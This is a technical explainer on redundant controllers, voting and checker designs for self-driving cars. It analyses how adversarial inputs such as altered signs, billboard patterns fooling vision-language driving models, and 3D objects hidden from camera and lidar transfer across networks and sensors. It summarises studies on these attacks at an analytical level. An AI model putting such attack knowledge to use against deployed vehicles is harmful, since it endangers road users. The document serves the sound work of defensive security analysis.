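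NASA limited the expense by giving the backup only the functions needed to get the crew through the critical phases of a flight. Knight and Leveson expected most projects to do something similar, because few could afford to duplicate all their software. For a car, this could mean a second stack that can keep the car in its lane, avoid obstacles and stop, but can't complete a trip. Such a stack can't vote on every manoeuvre, because it isn't built to decide things like when to overtake a cyclist.

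AI coding tools have made writing the software much cheaper, as the 69 attempts in Ron and colleagues' experiment illustrate. They do less to cut the cost of showing that a driving stack is safe, because each stack needs test drives and its own safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that retraining a network can introduce new faults even when it improves average performance. A carmaker that retrains one controller would therefore have to check again how often it fails together with the others.

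The combinations need testing too, as the Shuttle's launch delay showed. If a carmaker updates three controllers one at a time, the car runs two mixtures of old and new software before all three match. Each mixture has to work, including the timing of the votes.

It is also unclear whether a second stack is the best use of the money. Knight and Leveson pointed out that almost no experiment had compared N-version programming with spending the same amount on better testing or mathematical proofs of correctness. The one exception they knew of, Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that made programs fail together. Knight and Leveson thought this was because test designers tend to overlook the same cases as programmers.

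## Can one deceptive scene fool every controller?

An attacker can search for cases that testers didn't think of and set one up beside the road. An adversarial input is an object, marking or altered picture designed to make a neural network err, such as a sticker that stops it from recognising a stop sign.

An attacker can stage a deceptive scene without access to the car. Every controller that processes the scene receives the deceptive input, so separate computers and operating systems don't keep it out, and restarting a controller doesn't remove it. Whether voting protects the car depends on how many controllers the input misleads.

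### Why an input made for one network can mislead another

Attackers rarely know exactly which networks a car contains, so they usually develop an input against a network they have and hope it works on others. When it does, researchers call this transfer.

Even a little transfer weakens a vote. Suppose an input made against controller A fools it with probability a and, when it does, also misleads B and C with probability t each. If B and C respond independently of each other, a two-out-of-three vote goes wrong with probability

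a × (1 − (1 − t)²).

The vote stops about four in five of the attacks that fool A when t is 0.1, but only one in 25 when t is 0.8.

The usual explanation for transfer is that networks learn similar patterns. During training, a network picks up any pattern that helps it predict the right answer, including faint textures that people don't notice. *Ignition Phase* (2025) summarises Ilyas and colleagues' argument that these patterns are useful on ordinary pictures but easy for an attacker to change without changing what a person sees. Two networks trained on similar pictures will rely on many of the same patterns, so changing one pattern can mislead both networks.

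This explanation may be incomplete, since *RobustBlack* (2024) lists several competing ones, but it fits tests on networks that detect faked videos and images fairly well. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that whether attacks transferred between two detectors depended on whether they shared a basic design, pretraining or training data. Which of these mattered most varied with the type of attack, so two controllers that each resist one attack may still both be fooled by another.

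### Three traffic-sign networks under attack

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* directly tested a vote among three networks of different designs (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0), all trained on the same German traffic signs. The researchers altered about 6,300 test pictures using two attacks. The weaker one, FGSM, changes each picture once, and the stronger one, PGD, improves the change over ten steps. They also counted dangerous mistakes, such as reading a limit of 30 km/h as 80.

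| | Right, normal pictures | Right, weaker attack | Right, stronger attack | Dangerous mistakes, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.3% | 93.0% | 46.9% | 539 |
| VGG16 alone | 97.3% | 96.5% | 56.8% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.2% | 97.3% | 55.5% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 97.9% | 97.7% | 61.7% | 338 |
| Weighted vote | 98.2% | 97.8% | 60.7% | 62 |
| Soft vote | 98.3% | 98.1% | 61.9% | 66 |
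| Weighted soft vote | 98.4% | 98.2% | 62.2% | 48 |

*The weights favour networks whose mistakes are less dangerous. Both attacks are at the lower of the two strengths tested.*

Voting worked well against the weaker attack, which lowered the single networks' scores by about a percentage point each and the votes' scores by a third of a point or less. It recovered little of the loss from the stronger attack, which lowered the best single network's score by about 41 points. The best vote scored 5.4 points higher than that network.

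Even this gain may be overstated. In the study's first experiment, EfficientNetB0 had a weight of 0.573, enough to decide every weighted vote by itself. The weighted vote and EfficientNetB0 have identical scores on normal pictures but different scores under attack, which suggests that the votes and the single networks were tested on different altered pictures. The study doesn't state which network the pictures were made against. AlexNet's score is the same in both tests, so most likely each network alone was tested on pictures made against itself, while the votes were tested on pictures made against AlexNet.

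If so, the weighted vote's 60.7 per cent is what EfficientNetB0 would have scored alone on the pictures used to test the votes, and the best vote improved on it by only 1.5 points. Pictures aimed at AlexNet would also have made EfficientNetB0, a quite different network, wrong almost two times in five.

On either reading, the majority vote made far more dangerous mistakes than EfficientNetB0 alone. The tie-breaking rule may be partly to blame. In the first experiment, the system used AlexNet's answer whenever all three networks disagreed. If the researchers kept that rule under attack, the system broke every tie with the answer from AlexNet, the network the attack had damaged most.

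The results were similar on ArTS, a second set of signs. Under PGD at the higher strength, EfficientNetB0 alone was right 92.2 per cent of the time, the majority vote 90.6 per cent and the weighted soft vote 92.8 per cent.

The researchers altered image files, and a printed sign seen through a windscreen would be harder to control. But they didn't try to use one picture to fool all three networks, which were all convolutional. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) found that images designed to fool several models at once are better at fooling other convolutional networks. Results were less consistent for transformers, a newer design common in driving models.

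### Transfer between driving models

Larger driving models can share weaknesses too. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested three models that combine camera images with language. In the CARLA simulator, they placed deceptive patterns on roadside advertising panels. One pattern was meant to make the car keep going towards a pedestrian on a crossing, and another to make it turn towards a motorway barrier.

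A pattern made for one model was 73 to 91 per cent as effective on the others. As the car approached, it misled the other models in 65 to 79 per cent of frames, compared with 79 to 89 per cent for the model it was made for. With transfer this high, a vote among the three would stop few attacks. Fernandez and colleagues attribute much of the transfer to similar vision encoders, the parts that turn pictures into numbers. The evidence for this is thin, because the model with the most distinct encoder was almost as vulnerable as the most vulnerable one (0.81 against 0.82 on their scale).

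*Beyond Crash* (2026) also reports markings that worked in simulation on two driving models they were not made for. In a separate test, its markings steered a small physical vehicle.

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four planners by altering their camera images, using full knowledge of each planner's weights. The attacks caused collisions in up to half of the test scenes. The planners have different designs, but each scores a fixed set of possible paths and follows the one with the highest score, with no separate safety check afterwards. The same method worked on all four, which points to a shared weakness. However, the researchers fitted the alterations to each planner separately, so these results don't show whether a single altered image would mislead several planners at once.

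### Hiding an object from camera and lidar

Cameras and lidar measure different things, so a sticker that confuses a camera barely affects a lidar. Many researchers therefore recommended combining sensors as a defence, assuming that nobody could attack all of them at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) challenged that assumption by attacking both sensors through an object's shape, which affects both its camera image and its laser reflections.

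Their evidence came from several settings:

- In recorded street scenes, with the object added by computer, it escaped both sensors more than 90 per cent of the time.
- On a real road, a car's lidar missed a printed object in 107 of 108 frames, though it had detected an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. The researchers lost access to the car before they could test its camera.
- On a miniature road in the laboratory, a small printed traffic cone escaped both a camera and a lidar at 18 of 20 positions.
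- In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the cone in all 100 runs. It stopped for an ordinary cone every time.

Cao and colleagues never tested the complete attack on a full-sized car, and they knew the details of the software they attacked. The best defence they tried, smoothing the sensor data, still let 66 per cent of attacks through. They thought adding radar might help but would not solve the problem, because an object's shape also affects radar. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* later reported using one type of object to mislead camera, lidar and radar simultaneously, in experiments on a real test vehicle.

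Most of this work concerns sensor fusion, which merges the sensors' data into a single list of objects instead of having controllers vote. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2022 attack on lidar alone that defeated all eight perception programs tested, some of which also used a camera. A fused system can act on the fooled sensor's data. In a two-out-of-three vote among separate camera, lidar and radar controllers, fooling one sensor would affect only one vote.

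A newer experiment separates attacks on one detector from attacks on two. In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) inserted computer-generated pedestrians into 50 recorded moments of driving and checked whether a camera detector and a combined camera-lidar detector missed the pedestrians.

| Pedestrian designed to escape | Camera detector missed it | Camera-lidar detector missed it | Both missed it |
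|---|---|---|---|
| Neither detector | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Camera detector only | 78% | 23% | 20% |
| Camera-lidar detector only | 15% | 87% | 14% |
| Both detectors | 68% | 96% | 64% |

A pedestrian designed to escape the camera detector was hardly more likely than an ordinary one to escape the other detector (23 per cent against 20). Using different sensors therefore protects against an attacker who prepares for only one detector, but much less against one who can test designs on both. Li and colleagues designed a pedestrian to escape both detectors using only the detectors' outputs. When they replaced the camera detector with one they hadn't prepared for, both detectors still missed the pedestrian 54 per cent of the time.

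These pedestrians existed only in the data, with simulated lidar reflections. The second detector also used the camera, so the experiment doesn't show how well a separate lidar controller would have done.

Tests of attacks on several sensors at once are still rare. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and listed only seven that targeted combined sensors. They found that researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend combining sensors as a remedy without testing that remedy. More recently, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested attacks on the camera and on the radar, but excluded attacks on both together.

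### What happened on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported signs that consistently misled one production car's sign reader in real driving. But a broader test suggests that such attacks don't transfer easily from one car to another.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced three published methods for hiding signs. They used two research networks to make the altered signs, then drove four popular car models past them. Two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack worked in all three runs, and the other 28 had no effect. The success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers' tests of transfer between research networks.

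Both successful attacks fooled the same car's stop-sign reader. The other car that could read stop signs recognised every altered one, so no attack fooled both. This is encouraging for voting among controllers from different companies, whose networks may have less in common than those researchers download. However, Wang and colleagues drove at walking pace on a sunny car-park roof, and they used older attacks not designed to fool several commercial systems at once.

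They also found that three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment of the approach. Suppose the car gets ten independent chances to see the sign, and the attack has a 90 per cent chance of working each time. The probability that the sign stays hidden throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

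Memory has the opposite effect on fake signs, which need to fool the car only once. A fake with a 10 per cent chance of working on each of ten independent tries will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Memory also can't help if the car never detects the object at all. In Cao and colleagues' simulation, neither sensor detected the cone in any frame.

An attack's success against one component is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on the whole car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks made a detector fail more than 70 per cent of the time but had no effect once tracking, planning and control were included.

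### Training controllers to resist the same attack

Designers can try to reduce transfer during training. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) describes a large body of work on groups of networks dissimilar enough that an adversarial input fools only a few of them. One method, LOTOS, makes corresponding layers of the networks respond to different features of their input. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that LOTOS reduced transfer within the group. *Learning from Peers* (2025) reports that training networks against attacks on the whole group, while letting each adjust separately, led to less transfer between them than earlier methods did. That test used tiny photographs. Both methods also require the networks to train together, which separate suppliers may not accept.

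Adversarial training, the more common defence, hardens one network at a time by including adversarial inputs in its training data. This can undermine a vote. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that ordinary networks were sensitive to changes in different parts of a picture, while hardened ones tended to be sensitive to the same parts, even when their designs differed. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) suggests this is because hardened networks rely less on incidental textures and more on an object's meaningful features, which are the same for every network.

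The earlier formula, with invented numbers, shows how this could matter. If an attack fools an ordinary controller with probability 0.9 and transfers to each of the others with probability 0.1, it defeats a two-out-of-three vote 17 per cent of the time. Suppose hardening cuts the first probability to 0.4 but raises the second to 0.5. The attack then defeats the vote 30 per cent of the time, although each controller is much harder to fool. If transfer had stayed at 0.1, the figure would have been 8 per cent. This possibility is why a carmaker should test hardened controllers as a group.

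Mixing hardened and ordinary controllers might help. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that attacks transfer weakly between the two kinds, and *RobustBlack* found that attacks made against hardened networks were less effective on ordinary ones. But *Defense That Attacks* reports that such attacks remain effective on many kinds of network. Even if transfer between the two kinds is weak, a car with three controllers of only two kinds must have at least two of the same kind, and two are enough to decide the vote.

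## Do cars on the road vote, or use a checker and a backup?

Companies publish far less about the cars they run than researchers do about prototypes. None of the companies discussed here describes three complete controllers voting on every manoeuvre. In most of their cars, one controller drives and another system can take over. Some also have a checker that can reject the controller's plans. BMW has built a car whose systems vote, but only on whether to override the controller that is driving.

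### What Waymo, Tesla, Pony.ai and Nvidia disclose

Waymo compares the computer in its robotaxis to "two independent engines". Both normally run full workloads in parallel, and if one develops a fault, the other takes over. Waymo doesn't explain how the car detects which engine is faulty, or whether the engines run different software. If they run the same software, the second engine protects against a broken chip but not a software error that affects both.

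*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* examined more than 2,500 occasions in 2021 when test cars in California stopped driving themselves. Weaknesses in systems that were working, such as missing a pedestrian or predicting wrongly, caused five times as many of these occasions as faults did.

Waymo's cars also have a checker, a separate layer of software that verifies the paths the driving model proposes, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The checker may be only partly separate, because the large AI model on which Waymo bases its driving software produces both the paths and signals for validating them, and the software in the car has a similar structure. If that software overlooks a cyclist, both the path and the evidence used to check it may fail to account for her. Waymo doesn't say what else the checker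 relies on, or what the car does when the checker rejects a path. The same large model also powers the simulator in which Waymo tests its driving software and the program that searches its driving records for mistakes, so testing may miss the same errors.

Waymo's record suggests that a car can be safe without a vote among complete controllers. The company reports more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and in December 2025 it said its rate of serious-injury crashes was less than a tenth of the human rate. These figures describe the whole system, so they don't show how much the second engine or the checker contributes.

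Tesla came closer to a vote with the computer it presented at an investor event in April 2019. The computer had two identical chips, each of which worked out its own plan. The chips compared their plans, and the car acted if they matched. This is a two-out-of-two vote between identical copies, so it guards only against hardware faults. Tesla didn't explain what the car would do if the plans differed. It has since changed both the chips and the driving software, so its current cars may work differently.

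The Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai arranges its systems in three levels. *彭军详解三级冗余应急机制* (2026), from the talk show 赛博对话, summarises an explanation of them by the company's chief executive, Peng Jun. The main system drives the car. If it fails (odds of one in 10,000, according to Peng), a completely independent second system finds a safe place to pull over. If that fails too (one in a million), a third system stops the car in its lane. The summary leaves out what detects each failure and whether the odds apply to a trip, an hour or something else.

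Suppose the second system's own failure rate is one in a million. If it and the main system fail independently, both fail together once in 10 billion occasions. But if just one in 1,000 of the main system's failures has a cause that also disables the second, they fail together once in 10 million occasions, which is 1,000 times as often. The safety claim therefore depends mostly on the systems failing independently, and the summary gives no evidence that they do.

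Nvidia sells carmakers a safety system called Halos, which uses "three powerful computers". According to NVIDIA (2025), one trains the AI, one runs simulations, and only the third is for use in the vehicle, so they are not three voters. The description doesn't include how many controllers run on the third computer or what checks them.

### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driving systems to carmakers, divides the car's sensors between two channels. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each builds its own picture of the road. Mobileye ran a separate test fleet for each channel to make sure that both could drive alone. In the finished car, the camera channel is the main one and the radar-lidar channel is the backup. Within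 each channel, Mobileye also uses different methods for the same task. The camera channel, for example, detects vehicles both by their appearance and by triangulation.

To calculate the chance that both channels miss an object, Mobileye multiplies their separate chances of missing it. It expects that using separate channels will cut the driving data needed for validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands. Both the calculation and the reduction depend on the channels' errors being independent, or very nearly so. Gottschalk and colleagues found that a correlation of only 0.01 removes most of such a reduction, and neither of Mobileye's descriptions gives a measured correlation.

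Mobileye treats driving decisions differently from perception. Whether there is a car ahead has a correct answer, but two careful drivers may disagree about whether to let another car go first. A majority vote suits perception much better than driving decisions, and Mobileye says it does not rely on one for decisions because the vote could end in a stalemate.

Its alternative gives the three systems different jobs:

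1. The primary proposes a plan, such as overtaking a cyclist.
2. The guardian, which is a checker, decides only whether that plan is valid.
3. The fallback makes its own plan, perhaps to wait behind the cyclist.
4. If the guardian accepts the primary's plan, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car follows the fallback's plan.

The guardian makes a yes-or-no decision, so the car always has a plan to follow, even when the primary and the fallback disagree about the cyclist.

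Mobileye also gives a theorem about this arrangement. If each system fails with probability at most ε and the failures are independent, the probability that the whole arrangement fails is of the order of ε². The exact figure is easy to work out if each fails with probability ε. There are three ways for the car to follow a wrong plan:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its plan, with probability ε².
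- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its plan, and the fallback is wrong too, with probability ε²(1 − ε).
- The primary is right, the guardian wrongly rejects its plan, and the fallback is wrong, with probability ε²(1 − ε).

The total is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a two-out-of-three vote, because any two failures defeat either design. Mobileye's arrangement therefore removes stalemates but adds no protection against shared errors. If mud covers a lens that both the primary and the guardian depend on, the primary proposes to keep going and the guardian accepts.

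Mobileye applies a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to the car's plans. The rules set safe distances by assuming the worst that other road users might do, within stated limits. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue that matching the human failure rate is not enough, and that a company should also disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. Written rules make this disclosure easier than a vote does, because outsiders can read the assumptions and object to them.

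### BMW's vote on whether to intervene

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The driver may look away but must take over when prompted. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes its safety design, in which one controller merges the data from all the sensors and drives the car. Three simpler channels check that controller, one using the camera, one the radar and one the lidar. Each checks whether the car is staying within safety limits, such as a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. If at least two of the three find a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback path.

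This is a real two-out-of-three vote, but on a yes-or-no question, so three working checkers can't tie. A false vehicle detection by the radar alone doesn't make the car brake, and if the camera alone misses a real vehicle, the other two checkers can still intervene.

BMW's main reason for this design is testing. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that has stopped partly in the lane and comes into view only when the vehicle in front steers round it. They assume that this happens once in 50 hours of driving, that the automated car always crashes if it doesn't react, and that one crash in ten causes a severe injury. To keep such injuries to one in a billion hours, the automated car can fail to react only once in 2 million encounters. Proving that directly would take about 2 million encounters without a failure, and no carmaker could stage that many.

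Testing the channels separately takes far fewer trials than testing the whole car. In one example, three sensors each face 1,000 pedestrians. The first misses none, the second misses one and the third misses two. If their errors are independent, a two-out-of-three vote is expected to miss about 11 pedestrians in a million. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops.

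Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis. Their framework examines dependence in a separate step, which could change the answer a great deal. In Cao and colleagues' counts, camera and lidar detectors had an error correlation of 0.16 for nearby objects. If three sensors each missed two pedestrians in 1,000 and every pair had that correlation, the vote would miss between about 320 and 970 pedestrians in a million, compared with 12 if the errors were independent. The correlation may be too high for BMW's sensors, because it comes from detectors that missed objects far more often than two times in 1,000. But even a correlation of 0.01 would cause at least twice as many misses as independent errors would.

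BMW also couldn't use the vote to justify building the checkers to a lower standard. ISO 26262 allows lower-rated channels only if each could meet the safety requirement alone. No single sensor is reliable enough for that, so each channel had to keep the full safety rating.

A robotaxi has a harder problem, because BMW's system drives slowly on one type of road and has a driver who can take over.

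### How the Safety Shell chooses a channel

The Safety Shell is a research design for cars with two or more complete channels. Each channel can continue the trip, and they have a fixed initial order of preference. A component called the arbiter chooses among them without counting votes. In the version that *The Safety Shell* tested, it repeated these steps ten times a second:

1. Each channel builds its own picture of the road and plans its own path.
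2. The arbiter checks every path against every picture, which makes nine checks for three channels. For each moment in the next few seconds, it multiplies the chance of a collision or other harm by its severity.
3. If any picture shows too much risk on a path, the arbiter calculates how long the car could follow that path before it would have to brake hard to avoid the danger. A path counts as safe if this leaves at least 1.9 seconds, or if no picture shows a danger.
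4. If a preferred channel has a safe path, the arbiter may switch to it, but it waits at least two seconds after the last switch so that the car doesn't keep changing its mind.
5. If the current path isn't safe, the arbiter looks for a channel whose path is. It considers the second channel once 1.5 seconds remain and the third once 1 second remains.
6. If no channel has a suitable path and 0.4 seconds or less remain, the car makes an emergency stop.

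In one test, the first channel placed a pedestrian well away from the road, while the second placed her at the edge and predicted that she would step out. With 1.6 seconds left, the arbiter stayed with the first channel in case its error cleared. A tenth of a second later, the error remained, so the arbiter switched to the second channel, which avoided the pedestrian and continued the trip.

The researchers compared the Safety Shell with other designs in simulated traffic at 29 to 90 km/h. They introduced errors into one or two channels and counted crashes and completed trips. The table gives the results for missed objects and for a ghost pedestrian that only the second channel detected.

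| Design | One channel misses an object: crashes / trips completed | Two channels miss it: crashes / trips completed | Trips completed with a ghost pedestrian ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller, no checker | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | unaffected |
| Controller, checker and simple fallback | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% |
| Same, but the controller uses only space that both pictures show as free | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% |
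| Controller limited by two checkers | 0% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 100% |

When only the main channel missed the object, every design with a second picture of the road avoided a crash. With the Safety Shell, the car could also finish its trip, because another complete channel found a way past the object. The design with two checkers avoided crashes just as well, but it had no second planner, so its car got stuck behind a pedestrian walking in the lane.

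When two channels missed the same object, every design with only two pictures crashed in every run. The designs with three pictures survived because the researchers left the third one working. The tests therefore show what a shared error does, but not how often one would happen. *The Safety Shell* reports no known method for assessing how different two channels are or how far their unknown weaknesses overlap. The simulation also gave the checkers pictures as good as the main controller's, which probably overstates their performance, since real checkers are usually simpler.

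Another test shows an advantage of checking over voting. The researchers made two channels plan dangerous paths even though both had detected the obstacle correctly. None of the designs with a checker crashed, because the checker rejected paths that conflicted with what the channels themselves had detected. A two-out-of-three vote would have approved a dangerous path if both faulty planners had proposed it.

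### How checkers fail

The simplest checkers use the main controller's perception of the road. *The Safety Shell* points out that these checkers can catch a bad plan but not an object the controller missed. Safe-distance rules have the same weakness, however carefully engineers write them.

A checker with its own sensors can avoid this, but it is hard to make one that is both simple and capable. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) adds a safety layer to Baidu's Apollo software. The layer detects obstacles by grouping laser measurements, without a neural network, so engineers can state the conditions under which it will work. It doesn't need to recognise what an obstacle is. In simulation, the layer protected the car when Apollo's own detectors missed something in its path.

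The guarantee covers only obstacles and frontal collisions. It doesn't help if the main controller misreads a traffic light or expects a cyclist to go straight when she is about to turn. A checker that can't tell a bag from a child may have to brake for both. Bansal and colleagues note that nobody had yet built a safety controller that could do everything a car needs without largely duplicating its driving software. A checker that did largely duplicate that software would be as hard to verify as the controller it checks.

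Checkers also reject good plans. *SafetyNet* (2021) tested a learned planner with a layer that replaced its path if, for example, the path left the road or touched another vehicle's predicted position. In simulation, the layer cut collisions by 95 per cent and uncomfortable braking by 92 per cent, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5 per cent. In the Safety Shell tests, the checker with a simple fallback braked for the ghost pedestrian at 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit on a dry road, and ended every trip.

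Bansal and colleagues treat unnecessary overrides as a performance problem rather than a safety problem, which seems too generous because needless stops can cause harm.

Adding checkers makes false alarms more common if any one of them can reject a plan. Suppose each checker wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 good plans and wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 dangerous ones, and that their errors are independent.

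| Rule for rejecting a plan | Good plans rejected, per million | Dangerous plans approved, per million |
|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Any one of three | about 3,000 | 0.001 |
| At least two of three | 3 | 3 |

BMW's rule reduces both approvals of dangerous plans and false alarms. The rule in the middle row, which lets any one checker reject a plan, almost eliminates those approvals but triples the false alarms. If the checkers share errors, so that one dangerous plan in 10,000 misleads all three, both rules approve at least 100 of every million dangerous plans, and the middle-row rule still triples the false alarms.

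If the checker correctly rejects the main controller's output, that doesn't help when the fallback has no safe action left, such as when stopping would leave the car on a railway crossing. A simple fallback may also fail in the complicated situation that the main controller couldn't handle.

### Which design is harder to defeat?

The next table compares a vote with three kinds of checking. It assumes that each component runs on its own computer and that an attacker can't compromise the part that applies the rule. The last column describes an arrangement like BMW's.

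| | Two-out-of-three vote | Primary, guardian and fallback | Three-channel Safety Shell | One controller, three voting checkers and a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can healthy controllers cause a stalemate? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Compromised components needed to force a dangerous manoeuvre | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Compromised components needed to force a stop or a switch to the fallback | 2, or 1 if the healthy two disagree | 1 | 1 | 1 |
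| Shared error that defeats it | Two controllers propose the same wrong plan | Any two of the three are wrong together | All three channels miss the same danger | The controller and two checkers miss the same danger |
| Complete controllers needed | 3 | 1 or 2 | 3 | 1 |

Checking removes the stalemate but makes the car easier to stop. A compromised guardian can reject every plan, and a compromised primary can propose only dangerous plans so that the guardian rejects them all. In the Safety Shell, a single healthy channel is enough to expose a dangerous path, but this also lets one compromised channel stop the car by reporting obstacles on every path.

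A checker also tests only whether a plan is safe. A compromised primary could drive a passenger to the wrong address, and the checker would accept every turn. In a two-out-of-three vote, two healthy controllers that agreed on the route would overrule it. But a small, verified checker may be much harder to break into than a complete controller, so compromising two components may not be equally hard in both designs.

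Checking is cheaper mainly when the checker and fallback are much simpler than the controller. The Safety Shell loses that saving because every channel has to be able to drive. It may still appeal to a carmaker that can buy several systems that are each almost good enough to drive unsupervised, and *The Safety Shell* suggests combining such systems this way.

*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) modelled a driverless car on a motorway and compared a three-way vote with three designs that use a checker and a fallback. In the model, every complex component, including the checkers, failed on average once in 100,000 hours. In the main comparison, an eighth of the failure rate came from causes that could affect several components at once, and 30 per cent of failed components gave wrong outputs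 instead of going silent. If the system couldn't reach a decision, the car attempted a stored emergency stop, which worked 85 per cent of the time.

The result for voting depended on how often healthy controllers disagreed. With at most one stalemate per 100,000 hours, the voting car kept running longer than any of the others. With one per 10,000 hours, it came last for both safety and running time. This is because, at that rate, emergency stops after stalemates fail 1.5 times per 100,000 hours, which is more often than any single controller fails.

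One stalemate in 10,000 hours is less than one per year of continuous driving, and diverse controllers in city traffic might disagree far more often. But in the model, the trip ends at the first stalemate, whereas a real car could vote again a fraction of a second later or keep to its last agreed plan. The result is therefore strong evidence against stopping at every stalemate, but weaker evidence against voting itself.

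Over the period studied, up to 35,000 hours, the safest design had one checker for the main controller and another for the fallback. A design with a single checker for both came second overall. It stopped the car after any single failure, so it ran for less time but had less opportunity to fail again while damaged. By contrast, a car that votes among three controllers tends to keep driving after losing one, so it completes more trips, but a second failure is then more likely to be dangerous.

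Drago and colleagues also varied the share of failures with a common cause from 5 to 20 per cent, and the designs' ranking by average running time didn't change. This offers little reassurance about shared errors, because the model gave every design the same share. In a real car, a lidar-based checker may share far fewer failures with the main controller than two controllers trained on the same data share with each other, or it may use the same perception software as the main controller. The model also gave a simple checker the same failure rate as a complete controller, and the researchers haven't compared its results with real vehicles. Two of the five researchers work for TTTech Auto, which supplies safety technology to carmakers.
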